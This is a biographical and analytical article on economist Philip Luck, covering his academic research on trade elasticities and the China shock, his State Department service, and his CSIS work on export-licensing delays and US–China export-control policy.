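# Philip Luck: from academic trade economist to director of the CSIS Economics Program

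## Training, university posts, the State Department and the appointment at CSIS

Philip A. Luck is a trade economist who has directed the Economics Program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a nonpartisan policy research organisation in Washington, since January 2025. He also holds the Scholl Chair in International Business there. He joined CSIS from the US State Department, where he was deputy chief economist, and before that he taught at the University of Colorado Denver. He has written academic papers on imports, firms and wages, including work on the China shock (how the rapid growth of imports from China from the 1990s onward affected US jobs and regions). At CSIS he has written about export controls and how AI may affect US productivity.

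Luck moved into economic security, the field concerned with protecting a country's supplies, markets and technological position from disruption or pressure by other states. His years at the State Department link his academic career to his work at CSIS, but they are also the period about which the least information is public.

### Training and university posts

Luck earned a B.S. with honours in economics from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, then an MSc and a PhD in economics from the University of California, Davis. According to his personal website, the trade economist Robert Feenstra chaired his dissertation. Luck later used Feenstra's methods for estimating how demand responds to import prices.

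Neither the website nor the biography that CSIS publishes gives a date for any of Luck's degrees or university posts. Two versions of the same paper narrow the range a little. *In Search of the Armington Elasticity*, on how readily buyers switch between goods from different countries, circulated as a working paper in April 2014, and its title page lists Luck in the economics department at Davis (Feenstra, Luck and colleagues, 2014). When *The Review of Economics and Statistics* published the paper in 2018, his affiliation was Denver (Feenstra, Luck and colleagues, 2018).

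Luck seems to have held posts at Drexel University in Philadelphia and Claremont McKenna College in California between Davis and Denver. He calls both "earlier appointments", so Denver was the last of the three. The order of the other two is unclear. His Lawfare contributor biography, *Philip Luck*, lists Drexel first and his website lists Claremont McKenna first, but neither list is labelled as chronological. If he held both posts after leaving Davis, they were short, because he moved to Denver within about four years.

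At Denver he was an assistant professor, the entry rank on the usual American path to tenure. He was still there in November 2019, when he published *Intermediate good sourcing, wages and inequality* (Luck 2019), a study of offshoring, from a Denver address. If he stayed until he went into government in 2022, he spent at least about four years at the university.

### The State Department, 2022–2025

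The State Department's chief economist runs a small office that supplies diplomats with economic analysis. An archived page from March 2023, the U.S. Department of State's *Office of the Chief Economist*, divides the work into strategic advice, capacity building and outreach. According to the Center for Presidential Transition's job guide, *Chief Economist, Department of State*, the office briefs senior leaders on economic trends and pressing issues and keeps up contacts with economists outside government. It also helps train foreign service officers in economics, partly through the Foreign Service Institute, the department's school for diplomats. The chief economist reports to the undersecretary for economic growth, energy and the environment.

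The same guide puts the office's budget for fiscal 2023 at $300,000. That would pay for about two economists at the salaries the department was advertising in 2025, so the figure probably leaves out most of the staff. Kari Heerman, who joined as lead economist in July 2023 and overlapped with Luck for about a year and a half, mentions a team of seven in a résumé (Heerman 2025). Heerman's list of subjects includes Russia sanctions, economic coercion by China, supply chains and advanced technology. Besides writing memos, the work involved building data tools for diplomats, meeting foreign officials and companies, and setting up partnerships with economic analysts in friendly governments to study how China's economic model affects other countries. The résumé is Heerman's own account of one job in the office, but it is the closest public view of the work around Luck.

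Luck arrived in 2022, as did a new chief economist, Emily Blanchard, a trade specialist on leave from Dartmouth's business school. Tuck School of Business' *Emily Blanchard Named the Chief Economist for the U.S. State Department* describes the office's purpose as making sure that foreign policy benefits American workers and their communities, a much broader aim than security. Blanchard left in 2023, and Luck was acting chief economist from late that year into 2024. The stint was probably short. Export Compliance Daily's *Peterson Institute Economist Named State Department Chief Economist* (31 January 2024) reports that Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics had joined as chief economist. Luck remained deputy until he left for CSIS.

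Luck and CSIS both list the same four subjects for his government work: the evasion of sanctions and export controls, supply chain resilience, economic coercion, and the design of migration policy. He had already studied supply chains and migration as an academic, but evasion and coercion (one state using trade or investment to force a political concession out of another) have no obvious counterpart in his research. His biographies do not explain why he took the job. The new subjects may reflect the events of 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine that February, the United States and its allies responded with sweeping sanctions and export controls, and in October Washington put broad limits on sales of advanced chips to China. An economist who understood customs data would have been useful to the department whatever he had come to work on.

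Export controls, which come up throughout Luck's later work, are legal rules that forbid, or require a licence for, sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. Many apply to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, as advanced chips do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules for these controls and decides licence applications, so Luck's office could advise on them but did not run them. The Commerce Department also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations to which US suppliers may not ship controlled items without a licence. Sanctions are wider and can cut a country, company or person off from payments and assets as well as goods.

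### How trade statistics can reveal evasion

Export-control evasion means getting controlled goods to a barred buyer, for example through a third country or a shell company. Trade statistics can expose it because a diverted shipment usually still passes through customs somewhere. Nearly all countries record imports and exports under the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes whose first six digits mean the same thing everywhere. An analyst picks out the codes that cover the controlled goods and tracks trade under those codes from country to country.

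In an invented example, a group of allied countries sells $100 million of chips a year to country R and $5 million to its small neighbour K before a ban. After the ban, recorded sales to R drop to zero and sales to K rise to $65 million, although K has hardly any electronics industry. If K's chip exports to R rise over the same months from almost nothing to $50 million, the most likely explanation is that traders are routing chips through K to get around the ban.

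The analyst still has to estimate how much K would have bought anyway. One way is to look at goods outside the ban. If allied sales of uncontrolled electronics to K doubled over the same period because K's economy was booming, chip sales might have doubled too, from $5 million to $10 million. That would leave $55 million of the $60 million increase as suspicious.

Another check compares the seller's export records with the buyer's import records, since each sale should appear in both. Economists call the paired figures mirror statistics. If the allies record $65 million of chips leaving for K and K records only $20 million arriving, $45 million is unaccounted for, and some of it may have gone straight to R. Such gaps can also have ordinary causes. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, and a country may not count goods that only pass through. Freight and insurance can't explain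 a shortfall, because importers usually include them in the value and exporters leave them out, which makes K's figure larger.

None of this proves a crime. One six-digit code can cover both a chip that needs a licence and a cheap one that doesn't, and a smuggler can declare a false code. R's factories may also turn to suppliers in countries that never joined the ban, which weakens it without anyone necessarily breaking a law. Country totals don't identify companies, so investigators need records of individual shipments, where a trading firm that opened a few weeks after the ban and immediately began ordering chips would stand out. Such a firm may be added to the Entity List.

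Luck had some of the skills for work on evasion before he joined the government. In *Global supply chains, firm scope and vertical integration* (2019), he used very detailed Chinese customs statistics to work out where different cities sat in the chain of production. His working paper with Feenstra matched US production data to imports, at close to the finest level of product code, to estimate how readily buyers switch suppliers. Such estimates would also help to separate lawful switching from evasion. These links to his government work are guesses, because almost none of his own analysis there is public. His website and CSIS biography both state that he led work on evasion, but they do not mention its data, methods or findings, or any decision it changed.

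Secrecy is one plausible reason. The U.S. Department of State's *International Economist Job in Washington, DC* (2025), a vacancy notice for the same office from a few months after Luck left, describes a job that involves collecting data, building statistical models and analysing matters such as sanctions and trade policy, and that requires a Top Secret clearance. Much of what such an economist writes is presumably for internal use, whether or not it is classified. Outsiders can therefore judge Luck's academic papers and CSIS publications on their merits, but not his work from the three years in between.

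### The appointment at CSIS

CSIS announced Luck's appointment on 13 January 2025, a week before the end of the Biden administration, in which he had served. He took over the Scholl Chair from William Reinsch, who stayed on to continue his research and podcast and was still publishing regularly with the program a year later.

CSIS had recently set up an Economic Security and Technology Department, and Luck's job was to strengthen its economic research. CSIS (2025) gave the program three priorities under him: to identify what drives US technology competitiveness; to assess the economic security of the United States and its allies, including supply chains; and to find policies that would bring broad-based growth, secure markets and resilience to global threats. Navin Girishankar, the department's president, also put technology first, referring to "U.S. technology innovation, competitiveness,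 and economic security".

Technology is the new element. The announcement gives Luck's research focus as "trade, productivity, and technology issues", but the fuller description in its next paragraph is about how trade and migration affect firms, supply chains, wages, jobs and the demand for skills. The emphasis on technology therefore seems to have come at least partly with the post, and CSIS seems to have hired a trade economist with government experience to work on an agenda it had already chosen.

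The program's own page, CSIS's *Economics Program and Scholl Chair in International Business*, arranges the research around four "pillars of economic security":

- Economic strength at home, through innovation, investment, a skilled workforce and a robust industrial base. Research on immigration reform and on regulatory barriers to growth belongs here.
- Closer ties with allies, through joint technology development, shared standards, compatible industrial policies and linked supply chains, in particular as a defence against economic coercion.
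- The use of sanctions, export controls and investment screening (government review of foreign investments for security risks) to deter coercion, alone or with partners, and the question of how well these tools work.
- Global economic governance, meaning coalitions to deal with shared problems such as ageing populations, rapid technological change and climate change.

All four of Luck's State Department subjects fit into this scheme. Export controls share the third pillar with two other tools, and the program's stated interest is in whether they work, a question an economist can try to answer with data.

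Luck is also an associate editor of the *Journal of Geoeconomics*, a consultant to the International Monetary Fund and vice chair of the OECD's Committee on Industry, Innovation and Entrepreneurship. His website is the only evidence for these three roles, and it gives no starting dates. He also chairs the Geoeconomics Council of Advisers at CSIS. CSIS's published list of inaugural members names twelve people besides Luck, most of them economists at large companies, including the chief economists of Microsoft, ExxonMobil and Moody's Analytics. At least two have worked in the chip industry: Andreas Schumacher, who runs strategy at the German chipmaker Infineon, and Kirti Gupta, a former chief economist of Qualcomm. The members serve in a personal capacity.

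Luck works on technology controls, but much of what he has published or said in public since joining CSIS concerns tariffs, sanctions, coercion and immigration. In July 2025 he discussed trade negotiations in a radio interview, WUNC's *Economist Philip Luck discusses how trade negotiations impact the U.S. economy* (2025). His later work includes a February 2026 brief on reforming H-1B visas for skilled workers and an August 2026 commentary on a bill to write Russia sanctions into law.

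## Academic research on import substitution, firms and the China shock

Most of Luck's academic research examines what happens when foreign goods or workers become cheaper, more expensive or harder to get. His paper with Feenstra and two others estimates how readily buyers switch between suppliers. In another paper, he used confidential US Census records to study how firms and places changed when imports from China rose sharply. Neither paper is about security, but tariffs, sanctions and export controls are less effective when their targets can easily find other suppliers or buyers.

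### How easily buyers change suppliers

The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly buyers switch between two sources of a good when their relative price changes. When the sources are countries, economists call it the Armington elasticity, after the economist Paul Armington, who in 1969 treated goods from different countries as different products. Anyone forecasting the effect of a tariff or a fall in the currency needs a value for it, but economists still do not agree on one.

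Studies of a country's total imports tended to put the elasticity near 1, while studies of single products often put it at 3 or more. In a 2010 draft of *In Search of the Armington Elasticity*, before Luck was an author, Feenstra and colleagues argued that the two groups were measuring different things. Macroeconomists mostly looked at how buyers choose between domestic goods and imports as a whole, which the draft calls the macro elasticity. Trade specialists looked at how buyers choose between different foreign sources, the micro elasticity.

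The model allows for both. Buyers first divide their spending on a good between home and foreign supply, then divide the foreign part among countries, and each step has its own constant elasticity. The quantity they buy from country i, relative to the quantity they buy at home, is

Qᵢ / Qₕ = κᵢ × (1 − β)/β × (Pᵢ / Pₘ)^(−σ) × (Pₘ / Pₕ)^(−ω)

Here Pᵢ is the price of country i's version, Pₘ is a price index for all imports of the good, and Pₕ is the home price. The weights β and κᵢ represent how much buyers like home goods and country i's goods, apart from price. The micro elasticity is σ (sigma) and the macro elasticity is ω (omega).

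For illustration, let σ be 4 and ω be 1.5. If Korean steel becomes 10% more expensive relative to imported steel in general, the quantity Americans buy from Korea falls by about 32% relative to their other steel imports, because 1.1 to the power −4 is about 0.68. If all imported steel becomes 10% more expensive relative to American steel, imports fall by only about 13% relative to home purchases. With a macro elasticity of exactly 1, they would fall by 9%, and the split of spending between home and foreign steel would not change. The macro elasticity must therefore be above 1 for higher import prices to shift spending toward American steel.

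On these estimates, a tariff on one country would mostly shift buyers to other foreign suppliers, and a tariff on all imports would shift fewer buyers to domestic goods than its supporters might hope. Exports depend on both elasticities. In the 2014 working paper, Feenstra and colleagues give the example of a fall in the Korean won. The macro elasticity determines how much Koreans cut back on imports and how much foreigners switch from their own goods to Korean ones. Foreigners also switch from Korea's competitors to Korea, according to the micro elasticity, so Korean exports could respond strongly even if Korean imports barely change. Luck returned to competition between foreign suppliers at CSIS, in work on the effects of slow US export licensing.

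### Three versions of an answer

Estimating the two elasticities side by side required data on home production and imports at the same level of detail. Import records were easy to get, but the authors typed up the production figures for 1992 to 2007 from PDF files of the Census Bureau's *Current Industrial Reports*, which cover part of US manufacturing. This gave them 191 products, 80 of which matched a single ten-digit import code. After they merged overlapping products and dropped a few with unusable results, the 2014 paper had 98 goods, each with at most 15 year-to-year changes.

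Simply comparing prices with quantities understates how strongly buyers respond to price. When American demand for Korean ships grows, sales and prices both rise, which hides buyers' tendency to switch away when prices go up. On the US data, an ordinary regression gave a median micro elasticity of only 1.06. A method Feenstra published in 1994 addresses this problem by assuming that shocks to demand are unrelated to shocks to supply, and that the balance between the two differs from country to country. Each country's prices and sales are consistent with many combinations of demand and supply responses, but those combinations vary with the country's mix of shocks, so the analyst looks for the one that fits all the countries.

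The macro elasticity is harder to estimate because the gap between home and import prices is the same for every foreign country. The authors therefore pooled goods into broad sectors and assumed a single macro elasticity for each sector.

In the 2010 draft, Feenstra and colleagues reported a median micro elasticity of 4.4 and macro elasticities not significantly different from 1. The gap looked large and seemed to explain the old disagreement.

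By 2014 Luck had joined the project and the conclusion had softened. Feenstra and colleagues had tested their method on an artificial economy in which they set the macro elasticity at 2. With ten years of data, roughly what the US records offered, the method returned 1.40. Adding an equation that compares total imports of a good with home sales raised the figure to 1.52, still too low. On the US data the same change raised the macro estimate from 0.75 to 3.48 in electronics and from 1.01 to 3.60 in apparel, and left it above 1 in seven of eight sectors. The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that their earlier seminar talks had relied on the kind of estimate they now distrusted. Jumps that large are a reason for caution about the new sector figures, several of which have very wide margins of error.

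The median micro elasticity in the 2014 paper was 3.24 or 4.12, depending on the statistical variant. The macro elasticity was significantly lower than the micro one for 22, 29 or 50 of the 98 goods, again depending on the variant. Feenstra and colleagues had reported a general gap eight years before the article appeared in 2018, but the published version found no significant difference for two-thirds to three-quarters of goods.

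The two elasticities may differ even where the difference is not statistically significant, because quite large gaps could go undetected with so few years of data per good. In the 2014 paper, the macro estimate was the lower of the two for about 70 of the 98 goods. However, in tests on artificial data, the micro estimates were too high and the macro estimates too low, and both errors exaggerate the gap. The count of 50 is probably the least reliable of the three because it comes from the variant with the larger upward error in the micro elasticity.

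Later work supports a gap on average. In *Armington Elasticities and the Third-Country Effects of Trade Wars*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2022) estimated the 2018 model from trade flows, tariffs and domestic production, and found that the elasticity between home and foreign goods was 43% lower than the one between foreign sources. That is close to trade modellers' rule of thumb that the macro elasticity is half the micro one. The 2014 paper could reject that rule for only 31 of its 98 goods. A ratio of a little over half seems a fair working assumption for imports as a whole, but not for any particular product. Because the US data stop in 2007 and cover only some manufactured goods, they can't show how easily a buyer today could replace an advanced chip.

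### The China shock, establishment by establishment

The best-known account of the China shock is by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson. In 2013 they compared local labour markets across the United States and found that places more exposed to Chinese imports lost manufacturing jobs and did not make up for the loss in services. *The China Shock Revisited*, a working paper by Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) with Luck as fourth author, also finds manufacturing losses, but it finds that service jobs grew by enough, on average, to offset them. The research dates largely from Luck's Denver years, and he and his co-authors were presenting it at conferences by 2018. The paper came out in November 2024, while he was at the State Department, with a note that its views were not the department's.

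The authors used the Census Bureau's Longitudinal Business Database, a confidential file of nearly all private employers outside farming. It lists about seven million establishments (individual workplaces, such as plants or offices) a year and links each to the firm that owns it. Public statistics give only local totals by industry, but with this file the authors could see whether a town lost factory jobs because a plant closed, shrank or stopped manufacturing.

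They divided the mainland into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, and measured each zone's exposure to Chinese imports as

exposure = Σᵢ (Lᵢ / L) × ΔMᵢ / (Yᵢ + Mᵢ − Xᵢ)

Lᵢ / L is the share of the zone's jobs in manufacturing industry i at the start. ΔMᵢ is the rise in US imports from China in that industry, and the denominator is initial US spending on its products (domestic output plus imports minus exports). Suppose 10% of a zone's workers make furniture and 10% process food. If Chinese imports rise by 15% of US spending on furniture and by 1% of US spending on processed food, exposure rises by 1.6 percentage points (1.5 from furniture and 0.1 from food). The actual average rise was about 0.9 points over the decade from 1997 to 2007.

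American imports can also rise because of domestic changes, such as a housing boom that lifts demand for furniture. To isolate the increase caused by China's growing capacity, Bloom and colleagues predicted each zone's exposure from China's sales to eight other rich countries, as Autor, Dorn and Hanson had done. The estimates would still be biased if demand for the same goods surged in all of those countries at once.

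On average, exposure to Chinese imports lowered the growth of manufacturing employment by about 0.55 percentage points a year. Manufacturing employment was falling by 2.15% a year, so the shock accounts for about a quarter of the decline. Exposure also raised the growth of service employment, defined as all employment outside manufacturing, by about 0.4 points a year. Services employ more than three times as many people, so the estimated effect on total jobs is positive, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The paper therefore doesn't claim that Chinese imports created jobs overall, but it does claim to rule out a sizable loss. The estimates support this, since even at the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, average exposure would have cut total local job growth by less than 0.1 points a year.

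### When a factory stops being a factory

About 40% of the manufacturing job loss that Bloom and colleagues attribute to China happened at establishments that stayed open but changed their main activity. US law requires establishments to report their main activity every five years. For example, a plant with 200 workers might design and make electrical equipment. If the owner moves production to China and keeps 120 people to design, test and sell the product, the plant reports a service activity at the next census. The statistics then record 200 lost manufacturing jobs and 120 new service jobs, although the plant has cut only 80 jobs.

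Nearly all the switching came from makers of metal goods, machinery, computers, electronics and similar products, and nearly all of it went into wholesale trade, management and professional or technical services. The authors take this pattern as evidence against simple coding errors, which would be scattered at random. The switching effect is the most precisely estimated part of the manufacturing loss, but the total loss is much less certain, so the 40% share is a rough figure.

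Firms that were adding service jobs, though not necessarily in the same town, accounted for about 80% of the manufacturing job loss. Only about a quarter of the loss came from firms going out of business, after allowing for new firms. For US manufacturing as a whole, failures made up about two-thirds of the decline in jobs over the same years. The typical firm in this account therefore reorganised around Chinese production, and many of the closures in those years seem to have had other causes.

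These findings don't show that people who lost manufacturing jobs moved into the new service jobs, because the database counts jobs and doesn't track individual workers. Almost all the service gains were in establishments that paid well for their industry, and Bloom and colleagues think some of those jobs went to workers with different skills from the people who had lost theirs. They cite research by Justin Pierce, Peter Schott and a coauthor, who tracked individual workers and found lasting losses among those who started out in manufacturing.

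### Why some regions gained

The authors then compared two groups of commuting zones. The first has 143 zones with an above-average share of college graduates in 1990, mostly on the coasts and around big cities. The second has 325 zones with fewer graduates and a large manufacturing sector, mainly in the Midwest and the South. Between 1997 and 2007, jobs grew by about 1.5% a year in the educated zones and about 0.5% a year in the industrial ones.

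Chinese competition eliminated manufacturing jobs equal to about 0.21% of all local jobs a year in both the educated and the industrial zones. The educated zones were less exposed but reacted more strongly to a given amount of competition. The shock also added more service jobs in the educated zones, about 0.74% a year compared with 0.29% in the industrial ones. The net gain was roughly 0.5% a year in the educated zones and almost nothing in the industrial ones, which explains about half of the one-point gap in job growth. Switching from manufacturing to services occurred almost entirely in the educated zones.

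The "half" figure is uncertain. The two groups differ clearly in their service gains, but the difference in total jobs falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The method also treats each zone as a separate economy. If a firm closed a plant in Ohio and hired designers in California, the calculation would not connect the two changes, even though they are part of the same event.

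### The disagreement with Autor, Dorn and Hanson

Bloom and colleagues reran the 2013 analysis on the confidential records and got nearly the same answer, so better data don't explain why the two teams disagree about services. Bloom's team then changed one choice at a time until they reached their own result. Each row of the table keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Change | Manufacturing | Services | All jobs |
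|---|---|---|---|
| Autor, Dorn and Hanson's 2013 estimates | −4.23 | −0.27 | −1.18 |
| Confidential Census records | −5.00 | −0.37 | −1.02 |
| Newer industry codes | −3.84 | −0.03 | −0.80 |
| Imports relative to US spending, not per worker | −12.72 | 2.07 | −1.42 |
| Three five-year periods, 1992–2007 | −7.86 | 2.11 | 0.53 |
| One ten-year period, 1997–2007 | −5.39 | 6.45 | 3.92 |
| Allowance for earlier local job trends | −6.32 | 4.67 | 2.17 |

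The unit of exposure changes in the fourth row, so only the signs, not the sizes, are comparable before and after it. The service gain is statistically significant only in the last two rows, and it triples when the authors replace three five-year periods with a single decade. They prefer the 1997–2007 period because it begins and ends in census years, when industry records are most accurate, and because an early start picks up firms that were already preparing for China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. They also write that neither set of choices is necessarily right or wrong. That seems fair, but the most striking difference from the earlier study depends heavily on the choice of dates.

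The two accounts agree more than they seem to about how local residents fared. When Bloom and colleagues counted residents with work instead of jobs located in the zone, using official estimates based largely on household surveys, they found that more exposed places had higher unemployment and a smaller share of residents in work, though the fall in employment was of borderline statistical significance. They think the most likely explanation is that people from outside commuted to many of the new jobs in coastal cities such as San Jose and Los Angeles, but they leave that for further research. If they are right, a place could gain jobs while a smaller share of its residents had work, and the earlier picture of local hardship largely stands.

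### Suppliers, wages and immigration

Luck's two 2019 articles, one on offshoring and wages and the other on supply chains in China, study trade at the level of the firm. They look at where companies get their parts, which stages of production they keep, and how these choices affect their workers. *The Labor Market Effects of Immigration Enforcement* (2023), which Luck wrote with East, Hines and colleagues, examines a change in the supply of workers under Secure Communities, a programme that used local policing to find immigrants for deportation from 2008 to 2013.

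The programme started at different times in different places, so the authors could compare areas that already had it with areas that didn't yet. For the 2018 version, East, Luck and colleagues used 2005 to 2014 data from the American Community Survey, a large household survey. They found that employment fell among immigrants who were probably undocumented, including those who stayed in the country, and that both employment and hourly wages fell among US-born workers. If immigrants and US-born workers mainly competed for the same jobs, enforcement should have helped the US-born.

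That can happen when the two groups do different jobs in the same business. A builder who can't find labourers takes on fewer projects and needs fewer supervisors. Legal status had to be inferred, so the study can't identify undocumented workers with certainty, but newer evidence supports its findings. In 2026, Chloe East, the lead author, and Elizabeth Cox used the rise in immigration arrests under the second Trump administration to study the question again. They found no sign that US-born workers gained in the areas where arrests rose most, and US-born workers in industries that rely heavily on immigrants did worse.

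## Studies of export controls at CSIS

At CSIS, Luck returned to the question of how easily buyers change suppliers, this time when the obstacle is a licence rather than a price. A foreign factory that has to wait nine months for an American machine may buy a Japanese one instead. Luck has co-written a survey of how long US exporters wait for licences and an essay on how Washington and Beijing use export controls against each other. When he spoke to Reuters about the Entity List in June 2026, he seemed to want more restrictions.

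### The licensing survey

By law, BIS has nine calendar days for an initial review of an export licence application. It may then refer the application to other agencies, usually the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which then have 30 days to recommend a decision. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and, if necessary, to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. BIS must settle the application or send it to the president within 90 days of receiving it. The countdown pauses only in a few situations, such as while BIS waits for the applicant to answer a question.

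For CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, Luck and his deputy Kate Koren asked exporters how far practice had departed from this timetable. They ran the survey online between January and March 2026. Three industry associations passed it on to their members: the Semiconductor Industry Association, the Information Technology Industry Council, and SEMI, which represents suppliers to chip factories. Of the 41 people who opened it, 10 stopped after the screening questions, which left 31 usable responses. About two-thirds came from semiconductor firms. Nearly all came from companies with more than 500 employees and full-time compliance staff, and 77% of respondents had dealt with BIS licensing for over ten years, so they should know how long a normal wait is.

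Koren and Luck give percentages of those who answered each question, usually without the number of answers. The table adds inferred counts that best fit their figures.

| Answer | Share | Likely count |
|---|---|---|
| Average review took over 180 days | 56% | 15 of 27 |
| Average review took 300 days or more | 33% | 9 of 27 |
| Average review met the 90-day limit | 22% | 6 of 27 |
| Reviews became longer in the past year | 78% | 21 of 27 |
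| Delays lost the firm business or contracts | 54% | 14 of 26 |
| Delays damaged relations with customers | 62% | 16 of 26 |
| More than $10 million of exports delayed | 76% | 13 of 17 |

With so few firms, the percentages are very imprecise. Even in a random sample, 15 out of 27 would be compatible with a true share from about 37% to 72%. Koren and Luck acknowledge that their sample was not random. Firms with bad experiences may have been more eager to respond, and members of the three associations have a direct interest in licensing policy. They also warn that chip companies and large firms dominate the sample, that 31 responses are too few for comparing subgroups, and that they could not verify firms' answers. They could not separate licences for countries of concern from licences for allies. The associations did not pay for the survey or see the results before publication.

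Koren and Luck also quote BIS's average processing time for fiscal 2023, 38 days. That figure and the survey's measure different things, so they don't establish that waits have grown fivefold or more. The 38 days is an average over everything BIS licenses, including some firearms and satellite parts, and over all destinations. The survey covers mostly chip firms, most of which sell to China, and it counts each firm once however many applications it files. Chip licences for China may well have taken longer than 38 days in 2023 too. The better evidence of a slowdown is that 78% of respondents said their own reviews had lengthened over the previous 12 months, and 67% called the increase significant. These answers compare each firm's waits with its own earlier ones, although a firm that had begun to apply for more sensitive licences would also report longer waits.

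The amount of trade delayed is less certain. The survey report states that 76% of firms had more than $10 million in exports delayed, but Luck and his co-authors gave the figure as 42% when they cited the survey in their later essay. Both percentages are consistent with 13 firms, which is 76% of the 17 that seem to have disclosed an amount and 42% of all 31 respondents. This is also an inference, since neither publication explains the difference. The 42% figure is more misleading because it in effect counts firms that didn't disclose an amount as having $10 million or less delayed.

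The survey report also claims that delays affect "billions of dollars" of exports. One firm reported $6.5 billion, which Koren and Luck call an extreme outlier. The other large amounts they mention are $600 million, $160 million and $100 million. If those four firms are the 24% that reported more than $50 million, the other firms that disclosed an amount had at most about $490 million delayed in total. The total for all firms except the outlier would then be under $1.4 billion.

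### Why licences slowed down

Firms that named China as a primary market reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the other seven firms. With so few firms in the second group, one or two different answers could have changed its median a lot. Applications for China may also raise harder security questions. But 135 days is still well over the legal limit, which suggests that China alone doesn't explain the delays.

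Several respondents said that applications for China seemed to sit at the last stage of approval while officials waited for guidance from BIS's leadership. Others complained that BIS no longer told them where their applications stood. Some firms had hired lawyers with personal connections at BIS to find out, which is harder for smaller companies to afford.

Respondents to a second industry survey also described delays lasting months. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, surveyed 31 respondents in July 2026 for *Stagnated American Export Licensing Regime Eroding Competitiveness With China*. They came from a wider range of industries, including energy and healthcare. Most of the pending licences were for items that customers in China could already get from Chinese or other foreign suppliers. In the full results, 35% of firms cited delays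 to "deemed export" licences, which a company needs before it can share controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. Koren and Luck's respondents had the same complaint. However, the Council's members have much the same interest in faster licensing, and some companies may have answered both surveys.

Evidence from outside these surveys puts the start of the slowdown in early 2025. That February, Export Compliance Daily (2025) quoted an official with more than two decades of experience in export controls who had "never seen them stop like this". The Semiconductor Industry Association told members that it knew of no formal hold and expected processing to return gradually to normal. In July 2026, lawmakers were still complaining to BIS about late licences, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter relies partly on press reports, so it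 is better evidence of political concern than of how long the waits were.

Koren and Luck conclude that the problems are mainly administrative. They recommend more licensing officers with technical knowledge, automatic status updates, regular publication of processing times and outside monitoring of the legal deadlines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog, gives some support to the call for more staff. The part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024, although the workload had grown, and BIS had done no bureau-wide workforce planning since 2016.

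But BIS had about the same number of licensing positions in 2023, when it averaged 38 days. Unless many officers left after 2024, a staff shortage can't explain such a sudden change. If BIS's leaders chose to hold back licences for China, hiring more officers would not have released them. Koren and Luck recognise this possibility and ask BIS to tell applicants about any such hold and how long it will last, which would help companies plan but would not shorten the hold.

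### The arms-race essay

In CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* (2026), Koren, Scott Kennedy, Luck and Ilaria Mazzocco argue that the United States has damaged export controls as a security tool by using them too widely and then trading them away. Kennedy and Mazzocco study the Chinese economy at CSIS.

They first describe how the system used to work. US law allows export controls for national security and certain foreign policy aims, such as protecting human rights. The US usually agreed on them with other countries through groups like the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members have kept common lists of dual-use goods since 1996. Governments changed the controls when a threat or a technology changed, and did not offer them as concessions in trade talks.

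The shift began, in this account, with the Biden administration's controls of October 2022 on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China. The United States imposed them alone and extended them abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which puts a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction if certain American technology went into making it. BIS used the rule to claim authority over chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML until the Netherlands adopted similar controls. The United States also added more Chinese companies to the Entity List, from an average of 10 a year in 2014–2018 and 50 a year in 2019–2022 to 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Many of these companies had helped Russia get around controls, but Koren and colleagues think the United States was also signalling distrust of much of Chinese industry. Luck was at the State Department in 2023 and 2024, so the essay criticises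 the administration he served in.

Under the second Trump administration, the controls became bargaining chips. After the United States sharply raised tariffs in April 2025, China restricted exports of several rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The United States responded with controls on chip-design software and on ethane, a raw material for plastics that has no clear military use. In June the two sides agreed to undo much of this, and the deal included licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China. The pattern repeated in the autumn, when the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies and China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. By the end of October, both had suspended their new rules for a year.

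The essay describes three kinds of damage. Allies have less reason to join a US control and bear its cost if Washington may drop it in exchange for a trade concession. China invests more in replacing American products. When the United States briefly blocked chip-design software, Beijing moved money to local software firms and kept up the effort after the block ended. China has also built a control system modelled on the American one. In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan, and over the first two months its sales to Japan of the controlled products fell by 43% and its sales of rare earths fell by 78%.

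The Japanese figures show how much harm China can now do, but not that American behaviour caused it to act. The claim about substitution is also hard to test, because nobody can observe how much China would have invested without the controls. Gregory Allen, who directs the AI centre at CSIS, points out in Export Compliance Daily (2025) that in 2020, before the United States had restricted Nvidia's exports, Beijing told its industry to drop all foreign technology within three years. Luck and his co-authors accept that China's drive for self-reliance is old. They make the narrower claim that the controls won over Chinese companies that had been less committed to it, which is plausible and consistent with the software episode.

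As a remedy, they want Washington to use controls only for security and to agree on them with small groups of allies. The Wassenaar Arrangement takes about three years to adopt a new control, and Russia, which is a member, can block any proposal. A smaller group could act faster and would still leave the target with fewer alternative suppliers than a US control alone. They also want the United States and China to discuss ground rules, for example on how a company gets on and off a list.

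### The pause in Entity List additions

In June 2026 Luck criticised the government for doing too little. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* quotes him as saying that the United States had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. He compared the list to whack-a-mole and said the pause was probably letting American technology reach adversaries.

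According to Reuters' unnamed sources, an interagency committee had already approved more than 100 companies for the list, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, but the Commerce Department had not published their names. The sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, wanted to avoid a new escalation with China. BIS did not directly answer Reuters' questions about the delay.

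Luck's inference is reasonable, though neither he nor Reuters estimates how much technology got through. Advanced AI chips already need a licence for China whether or not the buyer is on the list. But listing a company extends the licence requirement to ordinary goods and alerts suppliers who may never have heard of it. Reuters' sources mentioned Chinese firms that had supplied parts for the Russian drones found in Poland, and dozens that had sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. An American distributor cannot easily recognise such buyers.

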